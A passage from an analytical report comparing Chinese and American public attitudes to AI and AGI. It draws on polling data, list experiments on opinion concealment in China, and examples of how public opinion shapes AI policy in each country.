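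The public relations firm Edelman (2025) surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025. It found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. It also reported that 54% of Chinese respondents "embrace" the growing use of AI and 10% "reject" it, while 17% of Americans embrace it and 49% reject it. Those labels exaggerate the disagreement, because respondents chose between "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" and "passionate", and Edelman counted the first two as rejection. Many of the Americans who "reject" AI may only be hesitant.

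Edelman also asked people whether they expected to gain from generative AI or be left behind. Even among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, only 36% expected to be left behind, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, February 2026) reported that trust in technology companies had fallen by three points worldwide in a year but had risen in China.

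The largest study is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It had just over 1,000 respondents in China and, according to KPMG, 1,019 in the United States. For questions about AI in society, the researchers randomly assigned each person to consider generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Across these four groups, 68% of Chinese respondents and 41% of Americans were willing to trust AI. These figures include trust in uses such as healthcare, so they don't measure attitudes to AGI specifically.

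| Statement | Fieldwork | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 2026 | 85% | 38% |
| I trust AI | October 2025 | 87% | 32% |
| People like me will be left behind by generative AI | October 2025 | 26% | 54% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's work lives | October 2025 | 71% | 40% |
| The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | Winter 2024–25 | 10% | 45% |
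| I am concerned about negative outcomes from AI | Winter 2024–25 | 67% | 75% |
| AI needs regulation | Winter 2024–25 | 63% | 72% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | Winter 2024–25 | 69% | 29% |

The two publics look less different in the last three rows, which combine the Chinese results with American ones from TechRepublic's *State of AI in America*. Despite their enthusiasm for AI, Chinese respondents were almost as likely as Americans to be concerned about it and to want it regulated. They differed mainly over whether the existing rules were good enough, with a gap of 40 points.

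People's trust in their governments to manage AI is harder to compare. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's chart, which has no figure for China. The Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI. The question about safeguards is the nearest substitute, but cautious Chinese respondents might not answer it frankly.

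### Polls about AGI

Several American polls have asked about AI far more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

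The AI Policy Institute, another group that favours limits, had asked about the race with China in June 2024. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The race argument therefore persuaded few voters in that poll, although it works well on officials.

Both organisations wanted results like these, and a supporter of AGI would not describe the alternative as "fast, unregulated". But Gallup got a similar result in a spring 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In it, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

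Wording can also shift the answers the other way. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 53% of Americans thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation, and 44% thought the opposite. Many people presumably want both new medicines and safety tests, so their answers depend on which of the two they are asked to give up.

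The American figures also show that liking AI products doesn't imply wanting a race to AGI. Ipsos found that 38% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm, while the Future of Life Institute found that 5% wanted fast, unregulated development of superhuman AI. If both samples represent the country, the two groups overlap by at most 5 points, so at least 87% of the people who like AI products (33 of the 38 points) do not favour racing ahead. Some of them may want AGI developed slowly and under strict rules.

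China has no good survey comparable to these. The closest are by the group around Zeng Yi, the scientist who would rather slow down on superintelligence. In April 2023 the group ran an online survey of 566 people about an open letter, popular in the West, that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. About nine in ten wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services, but only a little over a quarter supported a pause. An earlier survey by the group asked roughly a thousand people whether strong AI could and should be built, and most thought it could. These participants were not a representative sample of China, and many were students or researchers.

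In the 2019 World Risk Poll, conducted for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup came closer to asking people in both countries about AGI. It asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Among Chinese respondents, 59% expected mostly help and 9% expected mostly harm, whereas 47% of North Americans expected mostly harm. The question's wording also covers narrower systems such as self-driving cars, and everyone answered before ChatGPT existed. Still, the poll suggests that the difference between the two publics predates current models.

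Nobody knows whether most Chinese people want AGI. The 85% of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products were probably thinking of the products on their phones rather than AGI.

### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Surveys in China probably overstate enthusiasm for AI because of who answers them and what people feel able to say.

Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Edelman puts the share of people online at 92% in China and 93% in the United States, so lack of internet access is no longer the main cause. But people who join a polling company's panel differ from other internet users. In the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 89% of Chinese respondents said they deliberately used AI tools at least every few months, and about two-thirds had some training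 in AI or a related field. The official China Internet Network Information Center estimated that only 17.7% of the population had ever used generative AI by December 2024. That estimate includes children and leaves out other AI tools, such as voice assistants, but a gap this large suggests that the survey missed much of China's rural and elderly population.

People also hide their opinions, and political scientists have used list experiments to estimate how many do so. They split respondents at random into two groups and might show one group three harmless statements. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Party". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any one person thinks of the Party. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means about 70%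 of people support the Party. If 95% say they support it when asked directly, about 25% of respondents are overstating their support.

In a 2019 paper, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported four list experiments from an online survey in China. They found that direct questions overstated support for the political system by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments in two surveys in 2020. More than 90% of their respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. List experiments are imprecise, because a respondent who miscounts affects the result as much as one who lies. Some earlier studies also found much less concealment.

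These experiments measured support for the Party, which is much riskier to criticize than a chatbot. The distortion is probably small for questions about products and larger for questions about state policy. The least reliable figure in the table is therefore the 69% who think current safeguards are sufficient, since that question comes close to asking people to judge the government. Even if that figure were 25 points too high, the true one would be 44%, still well above the American 29%.

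Some of China's apparent trust in AI may also reflect a habit of giving positive answers, out of politeness, caution or real satisfaction. The same Edelman survey asked whether people trusted eleven kinds of people to tell the truth about generative AI, and between 80% and 88% of Chinese respondents trusted each kind. They trusted online influencers (84%) nearly as much as AI researchers (87%), while only 27% of Americans trusted influencers and 53% trusted researchers. Average trust in business, government, media and charities was also higher in China, at 80% compared with 47% in the United States, according to Edelman (2026).

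A rough calculation shows how large these biases would have to be to close the gap. Suppose 60% of Chinese adults resemble the Ipsos sample, in which 85% see more benefits than drawbacks, and the other 40% are only as positive as Americans, at 38%. The national figure would then be 66%, and subtracting another 25 points for concealment would bring it to 41%, about the same as in the United States. But both assumptions are harsh, and the second takes a correction meant for political questions and applies it to a question about products. The Chinese public is probably more positive about AI than the American public, though the gap is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

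Sincere opinions also depend on what people have heard. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Cao Xun tested this by asking Chinese college students about the social credit system, which rewards and punishes people and companies for their conduct. Students who learned that the state could use the system for repression supported it less. Chinese news about AI is mostly about progress, so support for AI might fall if the public heard more warnings from Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao. High support for AI in China is partly a result of the leadership's attitude, so it isn't independent evidence of that attitude.

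### How opinion reaches policy in China

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they watch public opinion closely because they fear unrest. Citizens complain through hotlines, official message boards and social media. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors tolerated a lot of criticism of officials but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. This lets the Party learn what people are angry about while making it hard for them to organise.

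Officials also respond more when they see a risk of trouble. Pan, Chen Jidong and Xu Yiqing sent online requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third of the counties responded to a simple request. Considerably more responded when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal Party member made no difference.

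Public anger has changed Chinese AI policy at least once. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms kept shortening the time allowed for each order, which led riders to run red lights and drive on the wrong side of the road. The article spread across the country, and Matt Sheehan has traced its influence on the rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules require companies to protect workers whose jobs are scheduled by an algorithm. The public's complaint was about working conditions and had nothing to do with how capable AI should become.

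Job losses are the most likely cause of a larger backlash. China's leaders are sensitive about unemployment. In August 2023, after youth unemployment had passed 21%, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. In July 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their fares. The dispute became a national argument online, but the cars kept running. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators had ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over his job. Neither response slowed the development of AI, but the ruling made it more expensive to replace people with AI.

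If unemployment did force Beijing to hold something back, it would probably be the AI+ initiative and not AGI research, because driverless taxis visibly put people out of work and training runs do not yet. The state could satisfy most of the complaints by delaying robots in factories while letting laboratories continue their research. Beijing's retreat from its strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, shows that it can reverse a major policy quickly under public pressure, though the virus and the economy were also reasons for that change.

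### How opinion reaches policy in the United States

American voters have more direct ways to influence AI policy, but government policy only loosely follows their views. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of all 50 states in which 41% of people feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared that it would go too far. In every state, more people feared too little regulation than too much. The Trump administration nevertheless spent that year trying to remove state rules.

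One reason is that many people have no firm view. About a third of respondents in that survey were unsure. Another is that voters choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and much else, so a politician can ignore a view that 64% of people hold if few of them base their vote on it. Americans also distrust government regulators. Only 25% trusted them to tell the truth about generative AI, fewer than the 27% who trusted chief executives, according to Edelman. A voter who wants stricter rules but expects the government to write bad ones won't push very hard for them.

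Job losses probably concern American voters more than AGI does. Stanford HAI reports a Pew finding that 64% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the next two decades, and just 5% think it will increase it. Americans are not especially worried that AGI will arrive soon. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public and experts mostly disagreed in their forecasts of AI capabilities, and that the public expected slower progress in 71% of those cases. Politicians who respond to voters may therefore offer retraining and protection from layoffs without restricting AI laboratories.

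American public opinion has been more effective at blocking AI measures than at getting strict rules passed. The Senate's near-unanimous rejection of a ban on state AI laws suggests that almost no senator wanted to defend the ban in public, though governors and child-safety groups had also lobbied against it. In California, polls commissioned by supporters of SB 1047 showed that most residents approved of the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

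Local opposition to data centres has had more physical effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, which is full of new data centres, were angry about electricity bills and gave Democrats two seats on the commission that regulates utilities. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* shows that more Republicans oppose building data centres than support it, even though Republicans are friendlier to them than Democrats are. Most opponents are worried about power, water and noise rather than AGI, but they could still slow its development.

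AI companies spent money on both sides of the 2026 midterms. Trump appears to have softened his language on guardrails in response to voters after his party's defeat, but it is much less clear that AI influenced how they voted. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and people had plenty of other reasons to vote against it.

The new Congress will be a better test of whether public opinion affects policy. If policy followed the polls, the bills by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence would have a good chance of passing, at least in a version that allowed development once someone had proved it safe. But most members of both parties still want to stay ahead of China, and Trump could veto the bills. American opinion has so far made it harder to weaken the rules on AI and to build data centres, but it has not led to any limit on AGI.
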